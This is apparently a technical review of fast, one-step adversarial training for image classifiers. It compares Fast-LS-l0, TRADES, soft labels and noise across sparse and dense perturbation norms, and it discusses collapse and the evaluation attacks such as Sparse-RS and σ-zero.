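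$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,L(\theta,x_i',t_i) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(h_i\,\|\,\tilde h_i).$$

The published formula has a stray minus sign before the first term, which would reward wrong answers. The noisy image replaces the clean one in both terms. With a training budget of 120 pixels, the noise can change 240 pixels and the attack another 120, so more than a third of the attacked image can differ from the original.

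The soft labels change slowly. If the network keeps giving the correct class a probability of 70%, the soft label for that class falls from 1 to about 0.80 in ten passes through the data. If the network instead keeps giving a different class a probability of 100%, that class overtakes the original label after seven passes. Images with scattered predictions get a smaller weight in the first term.

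Updating the soft labels slowly matters more than the other settings Zhong and colleagues varied. Keeping only half of the old soft label at each update, instead of 90%, lowered robust accuracy from 63.0% to 55.4%. Starting the updates at pass 30 of 100 gave 60.2%, and starting at pass 70 gave 62.8%. A $\beta$ of 3 worked as well as the default of 6, but a $\beta$ of 1 gave 58.7%.

### What the two propositions imply

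Zhong and colleagues prove one proposition about soft labels and another about mixing in the clean loss. With an ordinary label, their bound on how fast the adversarial loss can change with the weights is $2L_\theta$. With a soft label $y$, it becomes

$$2L_\theta\sum_{i\in S_+} y_i,$$

where $S_+$ contains the classes whose predicted probabilities rise as the weights move from the higher loss to the lower one. Probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all rise. At least one class is missing from the sum, which makes it smaller than 1.

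Label smoothing may make the bound only slightly smaller. With a strength of 0.1, standard label smoothing gives the correct class a label value of 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01. The bound falls by 1% if the correct class and eight others rise, since their label values sum to 0.99, and by 9% if only the correct class rises.

Soft labels also discourage extreme logits, an effect the proposition does not cover. With an ordinary label, a network can always reduce its loss on a correctly classified image by making its logits more extreme. With the smoothed label above, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by $\log(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$, and a larger gap increases the loss. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the same property in soft labels taken from a second network, but adds that there is no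 unified account of why soft labels improve robustness.

The other proposition concerns the trade-off loss, a weighted mix of the clean and adversarial losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \alpha\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Mixing changes the part of the gradient bound that stays when two weight settings come together from $L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta$ to

$$\alpha L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 2(1+\alpha)L_\theta.$$

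Zhong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.75, which reduces the perturbation term by a quarter and the constant from $4L_\theta$ to $3.5L_\theta$. The constant does not measure real jumps, but the perturbation term also falls by a quarter in the tighter bound without it. Mixing leaves every kink in place and makes it 25% smaller, just as multiplying the adversarial loss by 0.75 would.

That reduction is small compared with the differences between norms. $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.26 to bring the greatest Euclidean distance under l0 (26.8) down to the l1 level (6.9), and 0.13 to match l∞. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) note in an earlier version of the study, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, that a small $\alpha$ makes the loss smoother but can hurt robustness by giving attacked images too little weight.

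TRADES doesn't fit the proposition well. With $\beta = 6$, the stability penalty has six sevenths (86%) of the total weight, more than the 75% in the trade-off loss. If smoothness came only from giving attacked images less weight, TRADES should be the rougher of the two.

### The ablation

Zhong and colleagues tested the ingredients separately and together, always with a one-step attack. For sTRADES they used two versions of the attack: a label attack, which raises the ordinary loss, and a KL attack, which raises the KL divergence from the clean prediction. The table gives robust accuracy under sAA.

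| Added to the method | sAT | Trade-off loss | sTRADES, label attack | sTRADES, KL attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 55.4% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Self-adaptive training | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| Both | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

The ingredients' contributions overlap, so no single number describes how much each one adds. Self-adaptive training adds 30.4 points to sTRADES with the label attack but only 4.0 with the KL attack. Noise adds between 0.3 and 15.9 points. Results vary enough between runs that differences of a point or two mean little.

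The trade-off loss contributes least. When sAT already uses self-adaptive training, adding the trade-off loss raises robust accuracy by one point, but when noise is also used, it lowers robust accuracy by 4.6 points. The earlier version of the study concluded that soft labels matter more than the trade-off loss, while the later version stresses that the two work in combination.

Soft labels alone are not enough either, because plain label smoothing scored 0.0%. The proposition applies to both plain label smoothing and self-adaptive training, so it cannot explain the difference between 0.0% and 29.3%. Self-adaptive training gives each image its own target and reduces the weight of images that are hard for the network to classify. This reduction in weight resembles early stopping in 20-step sAT, which also keeps extreme examples from dominating training.

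Self-adaptive training has no effect for the first 50 passes, so until then the network trains exactly as it would under plain sAT. Either the decisive damage happens later, or the soft labels can repair damage done earlier.

### Why TRADES beats a simple mix

The trade-off loss and one-step sTRADES with the label attack both combine clean and attacked images and use an attack on the ordinary loss. Robust accuracy is 2.6% with the trade-off loss and 31.0% with sTRADES. With self-adaptive training, the gap is similar, at 30.3% and 61.4%.

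A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change that a perturbation causes in the logit of class $j$. The loss on the attacked image is then exactly

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y) = L(\theta,x,y) + \sum_j (h_j-y_j)\,\Delta_j + \mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,\tilde h).$$

The middle term is negative when the perturbation raises the correct logit relative to the others. A network can therefore lower its adversarial loss by inferring the correct label from the perturbation, as Zhao and colleagues propose happens in l∞ collapse. The trade-off loss keeps 75% of this reduction. TRADES omits the middle term and multiplies the KL term, which is never negative, by 6.

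In a two-class example, the network assigns the correct class a probability of 60% on the clean image. The next table compares the training loss when the probability is also 60% on the attacked image with the loss when a label signal in the perturbation raises it to 95%.

| Training loss | Attacked image at 60% | Attacked image at 95% | Robust accuracy in one-step l0 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial loss | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.0% |
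| With label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.0% |
| Trade-off loss | 0.51 | 0.17 | 2.6% |
| TRADES | 0.51 | 3.85 | 31.0% |

Only TRADES penalises the label signal. This calculation predicts the behaviour of the collapsed sAT networks, which classify attacked images better than clean ones. It is also consistent with the 59.6% robust accuracy of AdvLC, which, like NuAT, penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs.

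Self-adaptive training may work partly in the same way. With a soft label $t$ in place of $y$, the middle term becomes $\sum_j(h_j-t_j)\Delta_j$, which shrinks as $t$ approaches the network's prediction $h$, but a fixed smoothed label doesn't follow the prediction. This argument applies to Fast-LS-l0, which averages predictions made before the attack. It would not apply to sAT with self-adaptive training if the averages came from attacked images, and Zhong and colleagues do not specify which images they used.

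The explanation that the perturbations carry label information has not been tested under l0. TRADES also changes how much each image contributes to the gradient, which could matter even if the perturbations carried no such information.

Pan finds that the choice of comparison image also matters under l∞. Penalising the difference between attacked and clean logits preserved a robust region, but comparing the attacked image with the attack's random starting point destroyed it. According to Pan, that comparison trains the network to flatten the gradient the attack follows. Fast-LS-l0 also uses a noisy comparison image, but it adds the noise before the attack draws its own random start, and the noise improved robust accuracy.

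### Does robustness follow smoothness?

Zhong and colleagues measured the loss landscape in weight space for networks trained with one-step attacks on 120 pixels. The top Hessian eigenvalues were much smaller for sTRADES than for sAT, and differed little between the two sTRADES attacks. Self-adaptive training barely changed the eigenvalues but greatly lowered the loss surfaces. They interpret these results as supporting their theory that soft labels limit changes in the loss and the trade-off loss limits changes in its gradient.

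The eigenvalues show that sTRADES led to flatter regions, which could be a result of avoiding collapse. They don't directly test the proposition on the trade-off loss, because the proposition compares two losses at the same weights, while the eigenvalues were measured on the ordinary adversarial loss at the different weights each method reached.

The highest labels on the surface plots can be set against robust accuracy:

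| One-step method | Highest label on surface | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| sAT | 60 | 0.0% |
| sTRADES, label attack | 40 | 31.0% |
| sTRADES, KL attack | 50 | 55.4% |
| sTRADES, label attack, self-adaptive training | 15 | 61.4% |
| sTRADES, KL attack, self-adaptive training | 15 | 59.4% |

Lower loss surfaces generally go with higher robustness, but individual changes in height don't match the changes in robustness. Switching from the label attack to the KL attack added 24.4 points of robustness, although the eigenvalues hardly differed and the surface got slightly higher. Self-adaptive training then lowered both surfaces to about 15, but robustness rose by 30.4 points in one case and 4.0 in the other.

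The effect of noise is also hard to explain by smoothing. Zhong and colleagues left noise out of these measurements because it raises the upper limit on the distance between perturbations. If the noise counts as part of the perturbation, the greatest Euclidean distance grows from 26.8 to 46.5. By their theory, this should make the loss rougher, yet noise helped in all eight comparisons.

Methods that smooth the weights directly gave mixed results. Averaging the weights over training lowered the full recipe's score from 63.0% to 59.1%, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to too much smoothing. In the earlier version of the study, adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights, raised the score to 65.2%, but they left it out of the recipe because it requires extra computation. A flatter weight landscape may add a couple of points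 once training is stable, but these results don't suggest that it accounts for most of the 63%.

### Better training examples

The jump from 31.0% to 55.4% comes from the attack, since the training loss is the same in both cases. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gain to higher-quality adversarial examples, but they don't report whether the KL attack finds a higher loss or chooses better pixels.

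The two attacks differ in only one place. With respect to the attacked image's logits, the gradient of the ordinary loss is $\tilde h - y$, and the gradient of the KL divergence is $\tilde h - h$. If the network is confidently right about the clean image, $h$ nearly equals $y$ and the attacks are almost the same. If the network is wrong, the label attack pushes it further from the correct class, while the KL attack pushes it away from its current answer. The KL attack therefore spends less effort on images that the network already misclassifies, and it can't pass on label information that the network doesn't already have. (It does need a random start, because the KL divergence has zero gradient where the two images are identical.)

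Label information in the attack seems to matter little once the rest of the recipe is in place. In the earlier version of the study, attacking with the true labels gave 62.6%, compared with 63.0% for the soft labels.

Two further results from that version compare a better search with a smoother input landscape. Both build on sAT with self-adaptive training and noise, which has 43.8% robust accuracy. Adding ATTA's reuse of earlier perturbations raised this to 54.7%, while adding GradAlign lowered it to 34.4%. Replacing the one-step attack with 20 steps raised it to 61.0%. Better examples can evidently add 10 to 17 points even when the soft labels stay the same.

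With the TRADES loss, self-adaptive training and noise, it no longer makes a measurable difference whether training uses the label attack or the KL attack. A suitable loss can apparently make up for many of the weaknesses of a one-step attack, and a better attack can partly make up for an unsuitable loss. An experiment could test how much of this is due to smoothing by training networks with sTRADES on identical stored perturbations, with and without a penalty on weight curvature. Any gain would then come from the weight landscape, not from the examples or the stability term.

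### Other networks and other norms

Fast-LS-l0 also improved the robust accuracy of one-step sTRADES on newer architectures, though by less than on PreActResNet-18. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.6% on ConvNeXt and from 43.2% to 58.9% on Swin, compared with 31.0% to 63.0% on PreActResNet-18.

Under the convex budgets, Zhong and colleagues added their ingredients to one-step methods that were already stable and tested the networks with AutoAttack:

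| Budget | Original method | Original | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1, ε = 12 | Fast-EG-l1 | 45.4% | 49.2% |
| l2, ε = 0.5 | GradAlign | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| l∞, ε = 8/255 | GradAlign | 39.4% | 42.4% |

Under the other norms, the gains are 3 to 4 points. Zhong and colleagues take the much larger l0 gain as a sign that l0 training has the roughest landscape and so benefits most from smoothing. But only the l0 baseline had collapsed. sTRADES with the KL attack is a fairer l0 baseline because it was already robust. Self-adaptive training and noise added 7.2 points to it, about twice the gain under the other norms, even though it already included the TRADES loss.

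The l∞ baseline is also low. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) measured 45.8% for GradAlign at the same budget with a ResNet-18, which is higher than Zhong and colleagues' result even after smoothing. Better tuning might therefore have closed part of the gap.

### Earlier and later ways to smooth the loss

Smoothing was first used in one-step training to improve the attack. In *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2022) interpret the random start in l∞ training as randomised smoothing, an optimisation technique that replaces a function with its average over small random shifts. The average has less curvature, so an attack can take a longer step without overshooting. This smooths the loss landscape over inputs during the attack, whereas Zhong and colleagues want to smooth it over weights.

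The l∞ budget limits how far a random start can be from the original image, and most random starts barely change the network's output. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the change in output first. Their backward smoothing method adds a small random vector to the logits, uses one gradient step to find an input change that produces roughly that output, and takes the usual attack step from there, so the attack needs two gradients per image.

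On CIFAR-10, one-step TRADES with an ordinary random start reached 47.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD, only slightly above the 46.3% from the best run of one-step training with the ordinary loss. Two attack steps raised TRADES to 48.8%. Backward smoothing took the same time as two-step TRADES and reached 52.5%, close to the 52.7% of 10-step TRADES. Under l∞, the TRADES loss by itself therefore added less than a point, while changing the attack's starting point added several. Under l0, training with the TRADES loss produced a partly robust network where the ordinary loss produced a collapsed one.

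You and Lee change the loss and leave the attack alone. The ordinary loss is a convex function of the logits, and the largest eigenvalue of its second-derivative matrix with respect to them is at most ½. A Taylor expansion therefore gives an upper bound on the loss at any perturbation:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \le L(\theta,x,y) + \sum_j(h_j-y_j)\,\Delta_j + \tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2.$$

Training minimises the right-hand side, which You and Lee call the quadratic upper bound loss. It replaces the KL term in the exact formula for the attacked loss with a larger quadratic term, and keeps the middle term that TRADES drops. In the two-class example, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.30 when the model's confidence on the attacked image rises to 95%, so it still rewards a label signal, but less than the ordinary loss does.

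The bound covers only the perturbation the attack found, so a weak attack remains a problem. On a ResNet-18 at 8/255, the new loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM and from 45.8% to 47.3% for GradAlign. For FGSM with random starts, it lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5%, which You and Lee suggest happened because the loss flattened the landscape around misleading examples. The loss also raised accuracy for 10-step PGD training by 1.6 points, about as much as for N-FGSM and GradAlign, so its benefit isn't limited to one-step training.

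You and Lee also found that networks trained with the new loss had smaller input curvature, measured as the top Hessian eigenvalue averaged over 1,000 test images. They did not measure curvature in the weights. The benefit of the new loss shrank as the perturbations grew, for example from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 at 16/255 with PGD training. They attribute this to the widening gap between the bound and the true loss. An l0 attack can change logits far more than these l∞ attacks do, which would make the bound even looser, but they did not test l0 budgets.

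## What one-step training saves and what it risks under each norm

On CIFAR-10, Fast-LS-l0 is 2.5 points behind the best 20-step network and trains in less than a sixth of the time. Zhong and colleagues lead with this result, but the gap is wider on the other three datasets they tested. Under l∞, the best one-step methods come within about half a point of multi-step training, though several fail when the dataset, the network or just the random seed changes.

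### Time and accuracy under l0

The table gives robust accuracy under sAA, with training time in brackets. "Soft labels and noise" means self-adaptive training and random pixel changes, the two techniques that Fast-LS-l0 adds to one-step sTRADES. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign photographs, shrunk here to 32 × 32 pixels.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
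| Fast-LS-l0, one step | 63.0% (0.8 h) | 52.3% (1.4 h) | 72.4% (44 h) | 67.8% (9 min) |
| sAT, 20 steps | 36.2% (5.3 h) | 41.6% (4.5 h) | 61.2% (325 h) | 43.2% (63 min) |
| sAT, 20 steps, soft labels and noise | 61.0% (5.5 h) | 52.8% (5.0 h) | 74.8% (336 h) | 77.6% (62 min) |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 61.7% (5.5 h) | 50.2% (5.2 h) | 75.8% (359 h) | 67.4% (66 min) |
| sTRADES, 20 steps, soft labels and noise | 65.5% (5.4 h) | 55.3% (5.7 h) | 77.8% (360 h) | 75.4% (67 min) |

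The best 20-step network leads by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100, 5.4 on ImageNet-100 and 9.8 on GTSRB. One-step training is about 4 times as fast on CIFAR-100, 7 times on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 8 times on ImageNet-100, where it saves 316 hours on one graphics card. It would be 10.5 times as fast if training time depended only on the number of forward-backward pairs (21 against 2). The speedup is smaller partly because the TRADES loss adds 25% to the time of one-step sAT with the label attack and 50% with the KL attack.

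The CIFAR-10 gap is small but probably real, since the standard deviation across three runs of each method was only 0.7 points. The larger gaps are less precise. Zhong and colleagues tested GTSRB on 500 images, and the ImageNet-100 figures are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 images there too. With 500 images, the margin of error for the difference between two networks is about 5.5 points, or somewhat less because both are tested on the same images. Sampling error that size can't explain the GTSRB gap, but the true ImageNet-100 gap could be much smaller or larger than 5.4 points.

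The size of the gap also depends on the multi-step baseline. Fast-LS-l0 beats plain 20-step sTRADES on every dataset except ImageNet-100, but only by 0.4 to 2.1 points, and it falls behind when the 20-step networks also use soft labels and noise. Adding these raises 20-step sAT from 36.2% to 61.0% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 34 points on the other datasets. Much of the one-step method's performance therefore comes from techniques that also work in multi-step training.

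They also lower the clean accuracy of 20-step sTRADES on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 82.2%, while raising its robustness by 3.8 points. Fast-LS-l0 has a clean accuracy of 82.5%, which is no lower than that of the most robust 20-step network but 7 points below that of plain sTRADES.

The KL version of the attack is 4.6 points better than the label version on GTSRB but 0.9 points worse on CIFAR-10. Someone with a new dataset might have to train with both to choose between them, which would use up some of the time saved.

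### The best one-step methods under l∞

Comparisons under l∞ used to be hard to trust because each study had its own network and training schedule. For the FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao rewrote more than twenty methods in one code base. They ran each method three times, with 100 passes through the training data per run, using the same network, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation, and no extra data. They kept the weights that did best against 10-step PGD on held-out training images. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and training time in seconds. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

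| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% (7,027) | 26.9% (7,015) | 19.8% (28,573) |
| LIET | 50.0% (2,605) | 26.6% (2,344) | 19.9% (11,463) |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% (2,647) | 26.3% (2,657) | 19.6% (11,200) |
| NuAT | 50.1% (2,937) | 14.4% (3,092) | 10.2% (15,309) |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% (1,941) | 24.9% (2,063) | 18.8% (8,163) |

LIET, which tries to remove label information from training, practically matches PGD on all three datasets in 33% to 40% of the time. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent repeat would be valuable. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training, does almost as well but needs 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as PGD. N-FGSM scores 1 to 3 points lower than PGD and takes less than 30% of the time.

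A one-step method can also be slower than the multi-step training it is meant to replace. GradAlign took 35,944 seconds to train on Tiny-ImageNet, a quarter longer than PGD, and reached only 17.9%.

Pan and Yao say that one-step methods can surpass PGD training, but the clear wins are over PGD without weight averaging, which reached 44.3% on CIFAR-10. Their protocol applies averaging to the one-step methods, so PGD with averaged weights is the fairer baseline. *SORA* reports a similar gap for N-FGSM, which scored 44.0% under AutoAttack with a PreActResNet-18, compared with 46.2% for 10-step PGD. Well-chosen noise helped more than a second step, since two-step PGD scored only 42.3% even though it needs three forward-backward pairs per update and N-FGSM needs two.

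### l1 and l2

Under l1, Fast-EG-l1 trained 3.9 times as fast as the multi-step method of Jiang and colleagues but scored 5.5 points lower on CIFAR-10. The gap is wider than under l∞, though researchers have had more than twenty l∞ methods to choose from and far fewer for l1.

There is no comparable figure for l2. The GradAlign network of Zhong and colleagues kept 60.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5. *SORA* reports 53.7% for its own l2 version under 10-step PGD, with the same budget and type of network. Neither study trained a multi-step l2 network in the same set-up, and a baseline from another study would not be a safe substitute. The *SORA* network scored more than 6 points lower than the GradAlign network even though 10-step PGD is normally the weaker test, so differences in method and set-up can easily be larger than the gap between one-step and multi-step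 training.

The saving in time should be about the same as under l∞, because an l2 step and an l∞ step both need one gradient.

### When the result depends on the run

An average over three runs can hide a collapse in one of them. ELLE, a one-step method that penalises departures from local linearity, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. If two of the three runs agreed, they scored about 47% and the other about 3%. The same calculation puts the failed run at about 37% under 50-step PGD, so Pan and Yao probably would not have detected the failure with the PGD test they used to choose weights. FGSM with random starts varied by 5.3 points and FGSM-PGI by less than 0.1.

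Some published averages leave the failures unclear. For AAER, which penalises examples whose loss fell under attack, *SORA* lists 33.0% clean accuracy and 44.0% AutoAttack accuracy on a ResNet-18. An attack cannot raise accuracy in this test, so the two averages can't cover the same runs.

Results for NuAT reverse between studies. Using a ResNet-18, Pan and Yao found it stable on CIFAR-10 (50.1%) and poor on CIFAR-100 (14.4%). With the same type of network, *SORA* found it erratic on CIFAR-10 (18.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 19.2 points) and stable on CIFAR-100 (22.2%). The two studies used different training recipes, which was apparently enough to change which dataset NuAT failed on. The network also matters. In *SORA*, FGSM with random starts scored 42.5% with a PreActResNet-18 and 0.0% with a WideResNet-28.

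A method can also work up to some perturbation budget and fail completely just above it. MultiGrad, a one-step method that compares gradients at several nearby points, had 36.7% accuracy under 10-step PGD at a budget of 12/255 but 0.0% at 16/255. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher at 16/255, so testing on clean images alone would not have revealed the failure. N-FGSM's accuracy under attack fell more gradually over the same range, from 37.5% to 29.2%.

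A short training run can make a method look safe because it may end before a collapse occurs. At p = 32, the lp training of Mehouachi and Jabari still collapsed, but later than under l∞. Keeping only the best weights from a run can also hide a collapse. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10 in the FastAT Benchmark, which keeps the weights that did best on held-out images, but 0.0% in *SORA*.

Tuning can prevent some failures, but it uses up some of the compute that one-step training saves. On PathMNIST, the set of tissue images, N-FGSM with its usual settings kept 18.8% accuracy under 10-step PGD. Halving its step size raised that to 37.1% but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%. GradAlign stayed below 9% on PathMNIST with all five penalty weights that *SORA* tried. Six one-step runs take more compute than one 10-step PGD run of the same length.

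### Why gradient attacks can mislead under l0

Zhong and colleagues built sAA from three attacks, each with up to 10,000 iterations. It runs unprojected sPGD, then projected sPGD, then Sparse-RS, and stops attacking an image once one succeeds. They left out the adaptive step sizes and momentum that AutoAttack uses under other norms because these did not help under l0.

Sparse-RS, which Croce and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no gradients. It starts with randomly chosen pixels and colours, repeatedly swaps some of them for others, and keeps a swap if it brings the network closer to a mistake. This search is slow, so sPGD is much stronger below about 1,000 iterations, but with 10,000 iterations Sparse-RS finds many adversarial examples that sPGD misses. The table shows this for CIFAR-10 networks and an attacker who can change 20 pixels, using the stronger version of sPGD for each network.

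| Training method | sPGD | σ-zero | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 steps | 75.3% | 79.8% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sAT, 20 steps, soft labels and noise | 75.1% | 78.7% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 81.7% | 85.9% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES, 20 steps, soft labels and noise | 72.2% | 77.0% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l0, one step | 67.2% | 73.7% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

Under sAA, 20-step sAT is 27 points less robust than Fast-LS-l0, but testing only with sPGD would make it look 8 points more robust. A multi-step gradient attack is therefore not a definitive test of a network's robustness under l0, nor a definitive measure of how much a one-step attack misses.

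Zhong and colleagues attribute the problem to the non-convex budget, because the projection often moves the perturbation away from the gradient direction. But the budget has the same shape for every network, and sPGD beats Sparse-RS on networks trained under l1 or l2, so training must matter too. On one l1 network, accuracy was 17.9% under sPGD and 25.0% under Sparse-RS. Training a network against sPGD may cause sPGD's linear approximation of the loss to select the wrong pixels, which would not protect the network from an attack that tries pixels out.

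The gap between one-step and 20-step training also depends on the attack used for evaluation. On CIFAR-10, the best 20-step network leads Fast-LS-l0 by 5.0 points under sPGD and 0.7 under Sparse-RS. On GTSRB, Fast-LS-l0 is 2.6 points ahead under Sparse-RS but 9.8 points behind under sAA. Most of the gap therefore comes from images on which only gradient attacks succeed, and the 20-step networks were trained against a very similar gradient attack. The 20-step networks' sAA scores depend almost entirely on Sparse-RS, which was still finding new adversarial examples after 10,000 iterations, so a longer random search might narrow the gap.

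Random search gets harder as images get larger. In their earlier study, Zhong and colleagues tested sAT on 224 × 224 GTSRB images, and the network kept 88.4% accuracy when Sparse-RS could change 600 pixels. On 32 × 32 images, where Sparse-RS could change 12 pixels, the same share of the image, accuracy was 43.2%. The networks also differed, but Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller search space. The ImageNet-100 scores, where the attack had to find 200 pixels among about 50,000, may therefore be too high.

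### What σ-zero adds

Most l0 attacks fix the number of changes in advance. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead search for the smallest number that fools the network. They replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation,

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

The attack counts a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so it can follow a gradient towards fewer changes. It minimises the total count, divided by the number of input values, plus a loss that drops to zero once the network makes a mistake. After each step it erases every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3, rises while the network is wrong and falls while it is right. The attack never fixes which input values it can change, so any value with a steep enough slope can be added at any step.

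σ-zero beat sPGD, Sparse-RS and an older gradient attack in 17 of 18 comparisons. For example, with 24 values to change, it fooled one l1-trained CIFAR-10 network on 38.7% of images, compared with 36.2% for sPGD and 30.9% for Sparse-RS. These tests suited it in some ways. Cinà and colleagues counted single values instead of pixels, gave Sparse-RS only 2,000 iterations, and included no networks trained against l0 attacks.

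Zhong and colleagues adapted σ-zero to count pixels. It was weaker than sPGD on their CIFAR-10 networks, but on ImageNet-100 it was the strongest single attack against Fast-LS-l0, leaving 74.0% accuracy compared with 74.6% for sPGD and 76.8% for Sparse-RS. Since sAA does not include σ-zero, adding it could lower some of the published scores. σ-zero can't replace random search, because it also relies on gradients.

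### Checks for one-step training

Under any norm, the check for collapse that takes the least compute is to compare accuracy on clean images with accuracy under the training attack. If the network does better on attacked images, it has probably collapsed. This check misses some failures, so it also helps to hold out about 500 training images and regularly attack them with something stronger than the training attack. The margin of error is about 4 points, small enough to detect a collapse but too large to rank good methods. Several seeds are necessary, and even three runs without a collapse are weak evidence that the method is reliable. If 63% of runs collapsed, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collapse in three runs.

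For l∞, running 10-step PGD on the held-out images after each pass will catch most collapses, and PertAlign can give a warning between passes with almost no extra computation. The chosen weights still need to be tested with AutoAttack. SSAT, another one-step method, kept 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD in the FastAT Benchmark but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. Changing the budget, network or dataset requires new runs, even if the method has been reliable elsewhere.

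The same checks apply to l2. Anyone who needs to know how much robustness one-step training loses there should also train one network with multi-step attacks for comparison, because no published result gives this gap for a matched set-up.

Under l1, testing with SLIDE alone can miss denser perturbations, so the final test should use the l1 version of AutoAttack. A training budget larger than the testing budget may also help, since Fast-EG-l1 lost 12 points on CIFAR-10 when the two were equal.

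A network trained against l0 attacks should be tested with random search during training as well as at the end. Running Sparse-RS for 1,000 iterations on 500 images takes as many forward passes as going through the CIFAR-10 training set ten times, so a few such tests per run are practical. The final test should combine sAA with σ-zero, and the results should specify whether the budget counts pixels or individual channel values. For large images, Sparse-RS should run until accuracy stops falling, even if that takes far more than 10,000 iterations. Any network trained with 20-step attacks for comparison should be trained with the same soft labels and noise and given the same tests.
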